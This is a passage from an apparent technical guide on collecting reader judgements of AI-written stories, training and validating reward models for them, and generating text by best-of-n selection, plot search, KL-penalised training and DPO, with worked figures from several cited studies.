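Which group to ask depends mainly on who will read the generated text. General readers are the natural judges of stories for the public, even if an editor would disagree with their choices. They also cost much less. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid experts $75 for every ten comparisons of quality. At that rate, three expert opinions on each of 10,000 pairs would cost $225,000. They paid general readers about $15 an hour, but had to screen out people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their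 explanations.

### How many readers, and how well a score can do

Disagreement limits how well any score can predict readers' choices. Suppose that for every pair of stories, 80% of readers prefer one and 20% the other. Two readers chosen at random will agree if both side with the majority or both side with the minority:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

Suppose that 80% of readers prefer the more popular story in each pair. Two readers chosen at random will then agree 68% of the time, and a model that always picks the more popular story will match a single reader only 80% of the time. A developer whose reward model scores 78% on such data might try to improve it without realising that it can gain only two more percentage points.

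Asking a larger panel of readers about each pair makes the panel's majority more likely to match that of all readers. The table gives the chance of a match, assuming that the panel's members choose independently.

| Readers per pair | When readers split 80/20 | When readers split 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 90% | 65% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 83% |

Three readers are plenty for an easy pair, but even 21 will often get a close one wrong. Mistakes on close pairs matter less, because almost as many readers prefer the other story. Several readers per pair are worth paying for in a test set, but for training the same money may be better spent on covering more pairs with fewer readers each, because random errors partly cancel out.

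In practice, a developer observes how often readers agree and has to work back to the ceiling. If a is the rate at which two readers agree, the highest possible accuracy against a single reader is

ceiling = ½ × (1 + √(2a − 1))

For a = 0.68 this gives 0.8, as it should. The result is an upper limit because real pairs vary in how evenly they divide readers. If half the pairs split 95/5 and half split 65/35, a perfect predictor of the majority still gets 80%, but two readers agree 72.5% of the time, so the formula gives a ceiling of nearly 84%.

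Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance. For judgements of the quality of passages written by people and by prompted models, kappa was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. Together with the shares in the earlier table, these figures imply that two experts agreed about 77% of the time and two general readers about 55%. If so, a single score could match an individual expert at most about 87% of the time, and an individual general reader at most about 66%.

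General readers still had a clear average preference, because about 20 of them judged each pair and their differences averaged out. Their judgements are therefore useful for deciding whether people prefer one system's output to another's, but much less useful for training a reward model on what makes one passage better than another. A large sample of readers isn't necessarily representative, either. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI passages. Random error is tiny in a sample that size, but these readers had all chosen to take a quiz about AI writing.

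### Whether to show who wrote it

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, measured how much an authorship label changes people's choices. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of these retellings, in Barbara Wright's English translation, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people which of two passages better matched the named style. Some saw no labels, some saw the correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped. Thirteen language models made the same comparisons.

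| How often judges chose GPT-4's passage | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Swapped minus correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |
| Effect size (Cohen's h) | 0.28 | 0.70 |

Cohen's h measures the difference between two proportions, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. All 13 models showed a larger effect than people did. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by each of the 14, and swapping the labels raised the share of AI passages they chose by 25.8 percentage points.

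The models' explanations also changed with the label. One of the exercises bans the letter "e". Wright's version obeys the rule, but GPT-4's breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when the labels were correct and 64% of the time when it was labelled as written by a person, and one model's explanation credited it with avoiding the letter. Among people, the share choosing GPT-4's version fell from 39% to 18%. Only 31 and 33 people judged this pair under the two labellings, so the fall may be partly chance, but there is no sign that the label made people overlook a rule they could check.

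Queneau's fame may explain part of the effect on people, because the label for the human passage included his name. Haverals and Martin got much the same result with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested those only on models. Judging whether a text matches a style is also a narrower task than judging whether it is interesting. Judgements of interest could depend more on the label, since a shipwreck memoir loses much of its appeal if its author was never in a shipwreck.

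Developers should hide who wrote a text if they want to learn about the text itself, but show readers whatever customers will see if they want to know how a product will do. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their blind comparisons can't predict how readers will respond when they know who wrote the text. Removing the label doesn't always hide the author, though. Experts in the short-story study were much better than non-experts at telling machine stories from human ones, so some of their preference for human stories may come from recognising who wrote them. Researchers should also reveal nothing until readers have made their last judgement. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their writers after telling them that they had preferred AI passages, and many began to doubt their own standards.

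### Readers' preference for familiar text

Even careful, blind judgements can bring likelihood back into the score. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters systematically favour text that is familiar and easy to process, which they call typicality bias. They describe the reward that raters' choices imply for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p(y | x) + noise

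Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and p is its likelihood under a base model, used as a proxy for familiarity. If α is above zero, raters score the more likely of two equally good answers higher.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated AI assistants' answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, and found that the more likely answer tended to be rated more helpful. With likelihood measured as the average log-probability per token, α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. At these values, an answer one standard deviation more likely than its rival was rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

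In four other datasets, the more likely answer was preferred 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These results are weaker evidence about human readers because the test did not match answers on correctness, as most of the datasets had no separate ratings for it, and because GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one dataset.

The main test has a weakness too, because α could partly measure a sound preference for clarity. Of two equally correct answers, the clearer one may be both more likely and more helpful. The data also consist mostly of assistants' answers and summaries, where familiar wording is often desirable. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large when people judge which story is more interesting. A developer could test this by asking half the readers which story is better and the other half which is more interesting, then estimating α for each group.

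Zhang and colleagues also work out what happens when a developer trains a model to maximise the biased reward. Such training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, on the KL divergence from the base model. The best possible model under this objective gives each answer a probability q proportional to

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) / β)

Suppose two stories are equally good, but the base model finds one twice as likely as the other. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the trained model will write the likelier story four times as often. If β is a third of α, the exponent is 4 and the model will write it 16 times as often. Among equally good stories, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature. It matters most in creative writing, where many different stories can be equally good and familiarity then determines which is favoured.

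The derivation shows the direction of the effect but not its size. It uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer, whereas the measured α applies to the average log-likelihood per token. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 per unit of the average is only about 0.003 per unit of the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.03, which would hardly sharpen the distribution. Typicality bias of the measured size may therefore explain less of the sameness in assistants' writing than the formula first suggests.

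*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more judgements of the same kind doesn't remove the bias towards likelier text, because a reward model that learns raters' preferences perfectly also learns this bias. It is better to pair stories that have about the same likelihood under a base model, so that readers' choices cannot teach the reward model to prefer the likelier one. The developer could instead estimate α and subtract the likelihood term from the learned score, but that would also remove credit for clarity and, if the correction is too large, reward strange wording.

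### One taste or many

All of this assumes that readers' judgements should be pooled. In the online discussion about benchmarks for creativity, one participant proposed training a scoring model for prose on a large number of human ratings, as developers of image generators had done for pictures. He suggested hiring editors and literary talent scouts as judges, or using sales, prizes and reviews. He accepted that tastes differ in the details, but thought that people broadly agree about which prose is good and which is dreadful.

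The participant who had doubted compression scores rejected this outright. He thought there was no single quality to measure, and that replacing the crowd with editors would only mean the model learned the editors' lowest common denominator instead. He compared it to declaring one hamburger the best food in the world because it does well with everybody. The table illustrates his point with invented ratings out of 10.

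| Story | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle romance | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Horror | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Farce | 2 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Story told in footnotes | 3 | 2 | 10 | 5 |

Choosing by pooled score gives every reader the romance, which none of them loves, whereas choosing by personal scores would give each reader a story they rate 10. This loss matters more as selection becomes stricter. If a developer only wants to discard the worst half of a model's output, almost any sensible reader's taste will do. But someone looking for the best story in 10,000 is choosing among competent texts, and the best choice may depend on the individual reader's taste.

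Personal scores need far more data because each reader has to judge enough texts for the model to learn their taste. A workable compromise is to learn a shared score from everyone and a smaller adjustment for each reader. A new reader starts with the shared score, and the model adjusts it as they make choices. This requires a record of who made each judgement, which the critic believed many datasets discard. A developer of a major image generator told him they didn't know how much of the ratings the company paid for reflected individual taste.

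The low agreement among general readers fits his view, but it could also occur if they shared one taste and chose carelessly. Experts agreed far more, which suggests that people with similar training have similar tastes, though not that everyone else should defer to them.

Showing some readers the same pair twice, a few weeks apart, would help separate taste from carelessness. Suppose different readers agree 68% of the time. If individuals repeat their own choice 95% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from differences in taste, and personal scores could do much better than the 80% ceiling. If they repeat it only 70% of the time, there is little stable taste for a personal score to capture.

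## Training and testing a model of readers' judgements

A developer who has collected readers' choices can train a reward model to predict them, then use it to score thousands of texts that nobody has read. Training such a model is fairly routine, but checking whether its scores are reliable for the texts the developer wants to judge is much harder. The readers' choices are often between stories written by people, while the developer usually wants to judge stories written by a language model.

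### From choices to scores

A preference pair records which text won but gives neither text a score. The usual way to get scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every text a score r and assumes that a reader's chance of choosing text A over text B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each text an even chance, and each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Training minimises the loss

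loss = −ln P(chosen text over rejected text)

which is the surprisal of the reader's choice.

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the opening about the shrinking mayor a score of 1.2 and the opening about the grandmother 0.7. The difference is 0.5, so the model predicts that 62% of readers will choose the mayor. A reader then chooses the grandmother. The loss is −ln 0.38 = 0.97; it would have been 0.47 had the reader chosen the mayor. To reduce the loss, training raises the grandmother's score and lowers the mayor's. Each score moves by 0.31, which is the step size of 0.5 multiplied by 0.62, the probability the model gave to the choice the reader didn't make. The grandmother now has 1.01 and the mayor 0.89, and the model gives the grandmother a 53% chance of being chosen.

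Training cannot change only two scores. A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal representation of a text into a number, and training changes the weights of this network. Raising the grandmother's score therefore also raises the scores of similar texts. This lets the model score stories it has never seen, but it can also make the model favour the wrong features. If most of the winning stories in the data are long, for example, the model can learn to give long stories higher scores.

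Only differences between scores matter, because adding 100 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged. A score of 3 doesn't mean that a story is good, and a developer who wants a minimum standard has to set it by scoring stories whose quality is already known. The model also puts all texts on a single scale, so if readers prefer romance to horror by three to one, and horror to farce by three to one, it must predict that they prefer romance to farce by nine to one. It can't represent a group of readers who have the first two preferences but prefer farce to romance.

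### Scores, verdicts and untrained judges

A generative reward model writes its answer in words instead of giving each text a number. It reads two texts and names the one readers would prefer, immediately or after some analysis. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes one that first compares two stories for coherence, originality, emotional engagement and other qualities, then explains which is better.

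An untrained judge is a judge model that has not been trained on readers' choices between stories. It needs no new data, but its preferences are a by-product of its post-training.

A model that outputs scores needs the least computation to rank a large number of texts. It can rank 64 stories by reading each one once. Comparing every pair would take 2,016 judgements, or twice that if the developer also presents each pair in reverse order. A knockout tournament needs only 63, but one bad judgement can eliminate the best story.

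Written reasons help a developer understand the basis for a verdict, but they may be wrong even when the verdict is right. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a verdict between two texts has only two possible values, so a model can easily reach the right one for bad reasons, and ordinary training then reinforces those reasons. They trained a second model on 12,000 human-written critiques to list the points that a good critique should make. They then gave the reward model extra credit when its verdict was correct and its critique covered those points. On a set of general assistant tasks, GPT-5.5 judged 17% of the correct verdicts to have unreliable critiques, compared with 26% without the extra credit.

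### Learning from Reddit votes

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) compared all three approaches on stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts and vote on them. They built 43,827 training pairs from stories posted before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later ones. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as the winner.

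Raw vote counts would have been misleading, because a story posted early has more time to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if the story with more votes was posted later. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. The longer story had more votes in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until the longer and shorter stories had more votes equally often.

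A small reward model did better when trained with these controls, even though they left much less data. It reached only 65% accuracy on the test when trained on 395,000 pairs without the control for posting time. When trained on 1.03 million pairs with that control but without the one for length, it reached 70% and strongly favoured longer stories.

The votes seem to reflect something fairly close to interest. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while losers tended to be dry or confusing. Grammatical errors generally did not distinguish losers from winners. One winner was written for a prompt that asked for a twist in 50 words or fewer. It describes a singer bowing to thunderous applause, then reveals that she is washing her hair.

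Votes still depend on things outside the story, such as the author's reputation. In an earlier version of the paper, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) also cited reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

The table gives the share of test pairs in which each model chose the story with more votes.

| Model | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained to output a score | 78% |
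| Qwen 7B, trained to answer "A" or "B" | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained judge | 73% |
| Generative reward model, trained to reason first | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained judge | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained judge | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained judge | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained judge | 58% |

Training took Llama from near the bottom of the table to the top, ahead of much larger models. The untrained judges date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but general-purpose training is not a good substitute for training on stories. Li and colleagues tested six public reward models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on LitBench, and the models scored between 57% and 70%. The team's own best model also scored 70%, although its training data included some of LitBench's pairs.

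Adding reasoning lowered accuracy, which surprised Fein and colleagues because reasoning usually helps in mathematics and programming. They suggest that it adds noise to judgements of stories. Another possible cause is that the model learned from reasoning written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes only 70% of the time. The result is therefore stronger evidence against copying GPT-4.1's reasoning than against reasoning in general.

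### From human stories to machine stories

All of these figures are for stories written by people. Fein and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their trained Llama model to pick the best and worst of each 64. They showed these pairs to 46 crowdworkers, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. Readers preferred the story the model had picked as best only 56.4% of the time. The earlier version of the paper gave the result as 57% against 41%, and reported that the best untrained judge did no better than chance.

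This is a small advantage for such an extreme comparison. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 64 stories are nearly five standard deviations apart, while two stories picked at random differ by a little over one. If preferences also follow the Bradley–Terry formula, readers would choose the higher-scoring of two random stories only about 52% of the time.

However, the 78% and the 56.4% are not directly comparable. The first measures agreement with vote totals, which average out differences between readers. The second measures agreement with individual readers, whose disagreement with each other limits how well any score can match their judgements. In the experiment with imitations of famous authors, that limit was about 66% for general readers. If a similar limit applied here, 56.4% would be a modest success.

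The stories may also have been too similar. Language models tend to return to the same plots, so the best and worst of 64 might differ only in details. Some of the human-written stories that lost in LitBench were hard to finish because of confusing narratives, strange word choices or too many characters. GPT-4.1 seldom writes that badly, so a score that mostly detected such faults would do little to distinguish its stories.

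Asking the same crowdworkers to judge some of LitBench's human-written pairs would help to separate these explanations. If they agreed with the score much more often on those pairs, the problem would be the move from human to machine text. If they agreed just as rarely, it would be the difference between Reddit's voters and other readers.

Other results suggest that the score itself transfers poorly. Fein and colleagues tested their best reward model on five outside collections of preferences, which mostly involve edited drafts of machine-written text. Its accuracy was 52% over all 4,736 pairs. Accuracy on individual collections ranged from 47% to 67%, with the highest figure coming from a set of only 301 pairs.

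A developer who trains a measure on human stories should therefore treat it as untested on machine-written ones. About 400 independent judgements are enough to test it with a margin of error of five percentage points. Picking one story from 64 also puts fairly little optimisation pressure on a score's faults. Researchers put much more on those of LitBench's reward model when they later trained a language model against it.

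### Putting machine stories into the test

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, built a benchmark of 1,133 items. Each item has a prompt and four stories, one of which is marked as the best, so random guessing scores 25%. Language models wrote all four stories in 624 items. In the other 509, a person wrote one of the stories, and that story is always the one marked as the best.

GPT-4o did best among existing models, with 66.3%. Most existing reward models scored below 33%, and one scored 14.9%, which is worse than guessing. Existing models did much worse on the items with a human story, so they seem to favour machine-written text. A developer who used one of them to improve a model's stories could make those stories less like human writing.

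Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward models, called StoryReward. The version based on Qwen3-8B scored 75.0%, compared with 53.5% for Qwen3-8B without this training. The version based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.4%, up from 24.3%.

These models learned from about 94,000 pairs of stories, but only about 6,000 pairs use readers' behaviour to pick the winner, by comparing how many people read each human story. In about 30,000 pairs, the winner is a human story and the loser is a version that a language model rewrote to be worse, for instance by changing the ending. In another 10,000 or so, a language model wrote both stories, but it was given a human author's continuation only when writing the winner. Most of the rest compare stories by two language models, and the winner is either chosen by another model or assumed to be the larger model's story.

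Xia and colleagues first trained a reward model on plain pairs of human and machine stories, with the human story always labelled the better one. The model quickly learned to separate them but scored under 30% on the benchmark. They think it relied on superficial differences in language. Those differences evidently did not carry over even to the benchmark's human stories, because a program that recognised every human story and guessed on the other items would score about 59%.

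That 59% is also a reason to be cautious about StoryReward's 75%. A model can do well on this benchmark largely by recognising human writing, which does not help it choose among a language model's own drafts. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that StoryReward lags on the items with only machine stories, and suggest that finding the best of several similar, competent stories is still difficult.

The labels for the all-machine items may also reflect the taste of language models as much as that of people. Four judge models ranked the stories first. For the 394 items on which the models broadly agreed, people only checked the ranking, and kept it if they could not decide. People ranked the stories themselves in the other 230. When Xia and colleagues tried a common method of scoring stories with a language model, it picked the marked story in 94% of the all-machine items but only 54% of those with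 a human story. Readers rarely agree with one another as closely as the method agreed with the all-machine labels.

A separate experiment is closer to what a developer needs. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts. Two people ranked each set of 16, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. Xia and colleagues compared StoryReward's pick from each set with the picks of other reward models. Against each of them, StoryReward picked the lower-ranked story less than 30% of the time. All the stories were machine-written, so recognising human writing gave no advantage. But the other models had done poorly on the benchmark, and beating them doesn't show how much better StoryReward's choice is than a story picked at random.

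### Checks to run before trusting a score

A single accuracy figure can hide all of these problems. The table lists six checks that would expose many of them.

| Check | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen prompts | Keep all the stories for a prompt in either the training set or the test set | Accuracy falls on new prompts |
| Machine-written text | Have readers compare outputs of the model the score will judge | Accuracy falls towards chance |
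| Scrambled words | Pair each story with its own words in random order | The scrambled version often wins |
| Matched length | Test on pairs of similar length | Accuracy falls |
| Swapped order | Show each pair to the judge both ways round | The verdict changes |
| Reworded ideas | Reword each text while keeping its ideas, then score it again | The ranking changes a lot |

The first check can mislead if the pairs of stories are split at random. An average story in LitBench's training set appears in 1.7 pairs, so a random split of such pairs would put many of the same stories in both the training and test sets. The reward model could then do well on the test by memorising which stories had won. LitBench avoids this by testing on later stories.

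Surface features other than length can also mislead a model. Xia and colleagues found that very short and very long sentences occurred 12% more often in the stories StoryReward picked than in the stories marked as best, which suggests that the model partly treats uneven sentence length as a sign of quality. A developer can check for this kind of error by comparing the texts a score ranks highest with those readers rank highest.

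### The judge that preferred scrambled words

An untrained judge could also bring likelihood back into the score, much as readers' preference for familiar text does. If post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable, it may make the model prefer predictable writing when judging. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this by following two families of models through post-training.

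The families were OLMo 2 and Zephyr, both with 7 billion parameters, whose developers published a version after each stage of training. Each of the seven versions wrote 20 very short stories for ten prompts. To measure predictability, the researchers had each family's base model calculate the average surprisal of the other family's stories. Post-training lowered average surprisal by 7% to 9% for OLMo 2's stories and by about 24% to 25% for Zephyr's, so both families' writing became more predictable.

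The researchers then used the same seven versions as judges. They gave each one 200 pairs of stories by the other family and compared the probabilities it assigned to "A" and "B" as the next word after a phrase such as "The more creative response is Response". This method works even with base models, which cannot reliably follow instructions. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, averaged the results, and estimated how much greater predictability improved a story's chances of being chosen, with length held fixed.

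Post-training barely changed the judges' preferences. When judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. With only ten prompts, the true change could be larger, but Nik Khah and Bahreini put its upper limit at 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most.

A check on whether the judges could do the task at all gave a more troubling result. Each judge compared 60 stories with copies whose words were in random order. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the real story.

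| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base model | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo 2, trained on example answers | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo 2, trained on preferences | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo 2, final version | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base model | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, trained on example answers | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, trained on preferences (final version) | 40% | 98% |

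The version of Zephyr trained on example answers chose the scrambled words as more creative 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as meaning unusual, whether or not the text made sense. The other trained judges mostly answered "A" regardless of the order of the texts. Changing the format of the question made no difference, but changing "creative" to "better" fixed the problem. The researchers had accidentally asked for the "more better" response, but when they repeated the check with correct grammar, two of the judges also passed.

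The faulty judge could still seem sensible on ordinary stories. It preferred a finished story about a silver pitcher to one that repeated its prompt and stopped mid-sentence. A developer who looked only at such choices might not notice the fault. Nobody in this study asked which text was more interesting, but that question could fail in the same way as asking which was more "creative". The scrambled-words check should therefore use the exact question the developer plans to ask.

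Training also strengthened two biases that the other checks would detect. When the question was about creativity, the trained judges in both families favoured longer stories more than their base models did. The final versions also changed their answers more when the order of the stories was swapped. In OLMo 2, the average difference between the two orders rose from 15 percentage points in the base model to 37 in the final version. In a further test, none of the judges could reliably tell when a story answered a different prompt. Even when asked which story was better, they preferred the one that answered the right prompt only 50% to 70% of the time.

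Results from two families of small models and ten prompts are not enough to show that judge models in general don't favour predictable writing. The comparison is also flawed because the stories in each pair came from different stages of training. Later stages produce more predictable writing, so a judge that favoured some other feature of the later stories could seem to favour predictability.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to solve this with pairs of stories by the same version of Zephyr. Asking it for a story with a probability below 10% did not make the stories less predictable. Raising the temperature to 1.3 did, but also damaged them. In one, a character says that a river has not existed for centuries, although the map in the story shows it. A judge that rejected such stories might be rejecting bad writing, so the researchers did not run the judges on these pairs.

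### Rewording the same ideas

A score meant to measure the originality of a text's ideas may instead reflect how a model expresses them. In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, Domanti, Mock and colleagues (2026) report preliminary evidence that automatic scorers give higher scores to text close to their own style.

Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban (2025), in *AI is Misled by GenAI*, tested how the style of language models' answers affects their scores. Seven models and 30 people took a version of the Alternative Uses Task, a standard creativity test in which people think of unusual uses for an ordinary object. The researchers shortened the models' wordy answers while keeping the main ideas, then scored both versions automatically, using two trained models and two measures of distance in meaning.

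In their original wording, the models' answers scored higher than people's for originality, with a median gap of 1.46 standard deviations. Rewording cut the gap to 0.80, so nearly half of the models' apparent advantage came from the wording. The rest may reflect better ideas, or features of style that survived the rewording. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen model answer would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about 85% of the time before rewording and 71% afterwards.

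The models' answers also varied less than people's. Rewording the answers narrowed this gap only from 0.85 to 0.57 standard deviations, so much of the sameness was in the ideas rather than the wording.

This check needs more care with stories, because wording is part of what makes a story worth reading. A plain paraphrase of the opening about the shrinking mayor should score lower than the original. A developer could instead have one model reword all the stories in a test, including those by people, and see whether the ranking changes. If the machine-written stories drop well below the human ones, their original scores probably depended on their style. The developer would then need to ask readers whether they like that style enough to justify those scores.

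## Generating text that scores well

A developer can use a validated score to choose among finished texts, to steer a story while the model writes it, or to train the model. These methods differ mainly in optimisation strength, meaning how far they move the output from what the model would normally write. A stronger method can produce better text, but it depends more on the score being accurate.

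### Keeping the best of n

The simplest method is best-of-n. The developer generates n texts for the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This needs no training and works with any model and any score, but each text kept takes as much computation as generating n texts.

KL divergence measures how strong this selection is. Let u be the share of the model's texts that score lower than a given text. That text is then n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as common among the texts the developer keeps as in the model's ordinary output. With n at 64, the highest-scoring texts become almost 64 times as common, while a text from the middle of the range practically disappears. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the kept texts gives

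KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is about 4.6 bits. The last column of the table shows how many standard deviations above average the kept text will score if scores follow a bell curve.

| Texts generated | KL divergence (nats) | Expected score of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
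| 1,024 | 5.9 | 3.2 |

Generating 1,024 texts instead of 64 takes 16 times as much compute but raises the best score by only about 0.9 of a standard deviation. Best-of-n also can't make any text more than n times as likely. If a model writes a wonderful opening once in a million attempts, a developer who keeps the best of 64 will almost never see it. The same limit gives some protection against rare texts that score well because of a fault in the scoring.

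In Fein and colleagues' test, readers only slightly preferred the highest-scoring of 64 stories to the lowest-scoring, so a higher score does not necessarily benefit readers.

### Searching over plots

Best-of-n wastes computation by finishing stories that go wrong early. A developer can instead score the stories at several points while the model writes them, and continue only the promising ones.

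Selecting at each step changes the output much more than selecting among complete stories, for the same amount of generated text. Suppose the model writes a story in eight steps, and at each step the developer generates four continuations and keeps the best. This generates as much text as four complete stories, but the KL divergence from the original model is eight times that of best-of-4, or 5.1 nats. Best-of-n would need about 440 complete stories to reach the same divergence. With 32 shorter steps, the amount of text is the same, but best-of-n would need nearly two billion stories to match it.

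*COS(M+O)S* (Materzok, 2025) uses a more elaborate search with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. The method is Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used in programs that play Go. Each plot is a list of 32 bullet points, and each branch of the tree is a different way the plot could develop. In each of 100 rounds per prompt, the search follows a branch from the opening, favouring branches with a high average score or few visits. Llama then proposes what could happen next and writes the next part of the plot. Once at least half of the plot exists, a value model scores it, and the search adds that score to the average for every decision that led there.

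The value model estimates the probability that a plot belongs with a set of "good" stories rather than "bad" ones, which include stories by weaker language models. One of its inputs is a curiosity index, which gives each token a score based on its surprisal s in bits:

I(s) = exp(−(s − 4)² / (2 × 0.6²))

The index is the average of these token scores. A token with 4 bits scores 1, one with 3 or 5 bits scores 0.25, and one with 12 bits scores almost 0. Scoring each token is better than scoring a text's average surprisal, because a mixture of random letters and repeated phrases can average 4 bits even though hardly any of its tokens are near 4 bits.

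The index still doesn't distinguish good surprises from bad ones. In the sentence about the dog, "bishop" and "although" would both have 12 bits of surprisal, so both would score close to zero. Replacing "ball" with "bishop" would lower the sentence's index from 0.13 to 0.08. The best target also depends on the model used to measure surprisal. Materzok found that a target of 4 bits best separated good stories from bad ones with a model of about 3 billion parameters, but the best target was around 10 bits with a model of 360 million.

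This kind of search also has to score unfinished stories. Materzok's value model became more accurate as the plot progressed, so its early scores are the least reliable, and the search could discard a detective story whose interest depends on the last chapter.

### Reward minus a penalty

Best-of-n and search leave the model unchanged, so the developer pays for the extra writing with every new story. Training moves most of this cost to the start, but it has no built-in limit like n. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p(y) is the original model's probability for a text y, q(y) is the trained model's, and r(y) is the reward, training maximises

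J = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / p(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the original model, and β sets how much it matters.

This objective has an exact solution. Define

q*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting q* into the objective turns it into

J = β ln Z − β × KL(q, q*)

The term β ln Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best model is therefore q*, the original distribution multiplied by exp(r/β). The *Verbalized Sampling* formula for raters' bias towards familiar text is this same solution, with the bias included in the reward.

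Likelihood thus stays in the objective as a prior, the starting belief in Bayes's rule, and the reward serves as the evidence. Suppose a model can write only three texts: a dull one, a fresh one, and some gibberish that wrongly gets a high score. At β = 2, the dull text gets a weight of 0.90 × e⁰ = 0.90, the fresh text 0.099 × e¹ = 0.269, and the gibberish 0.001 × e⁴ = 0.055. Each text's share of the output is its weight divided by the total, 1.224. The last column shows the result of best-of-64 with the same scores.

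| Text | Original probability | Reward | β = 4 | β = 2 | β = 1 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.900 | 0 | 84% | 74% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Fresh | 0.099 | 2 | 15% | 22% | 16% | 94% |
| Gibberish | 0.001 | 8 | 0.7% | 4% | 65% | 6% |

Halving β from 2 to 1 squares the factor for the gibberish, raising it from about 55 to about 3,000. The average reward rises from 0.8 to 5.5, although most of the output is now worthless. The fresh text starts out 99 times as likely as the gibberish, but it stays more likely only while β is above about 1.3.

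In this example, no setting of β gives the developer mostly fresh text. The fresh text's share peaks at about 26%, when β is near 1.4. Fresh text exceeds dull text only when β is below 0.91, and by then gibberish makes up about four-fifths of the output.

Best-of-64 does far better because it uses only the order of the scores, so a gibberish score of 8 has the same effect as a score of 2.1. The gibberish is chosen only when it appears among the 64 texts, which happens 6% of the time. With 1,024 texts, it would be chosen 64% of the time. Capping rewards at 2 has a similar benefit. With a β of 0.5, the fresh text would then make up 85% of the output and the gibberish less than 1%.

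The prior is whichever model the developer starts with. If that model is an assistant that keeps writing the same few stories, the penalty also makes it harder to train the model away from them.

### Training on preference pairs

Rearranging the solution gives the reward that any trained model implies:

r(y) = β ln[q(y) / p(y)] + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out when the developer compares two of them. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the writing model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model:

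loss = −ln σ(β ln[q(chosen) / p(chosen)] − β ln[q(rejected) / p(rejected)])

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen story and halved that of the rejected one. The chosen story's ratio is now four times the rejected story's, so the model implies that readers would prefer the chosen story 80% of the time.

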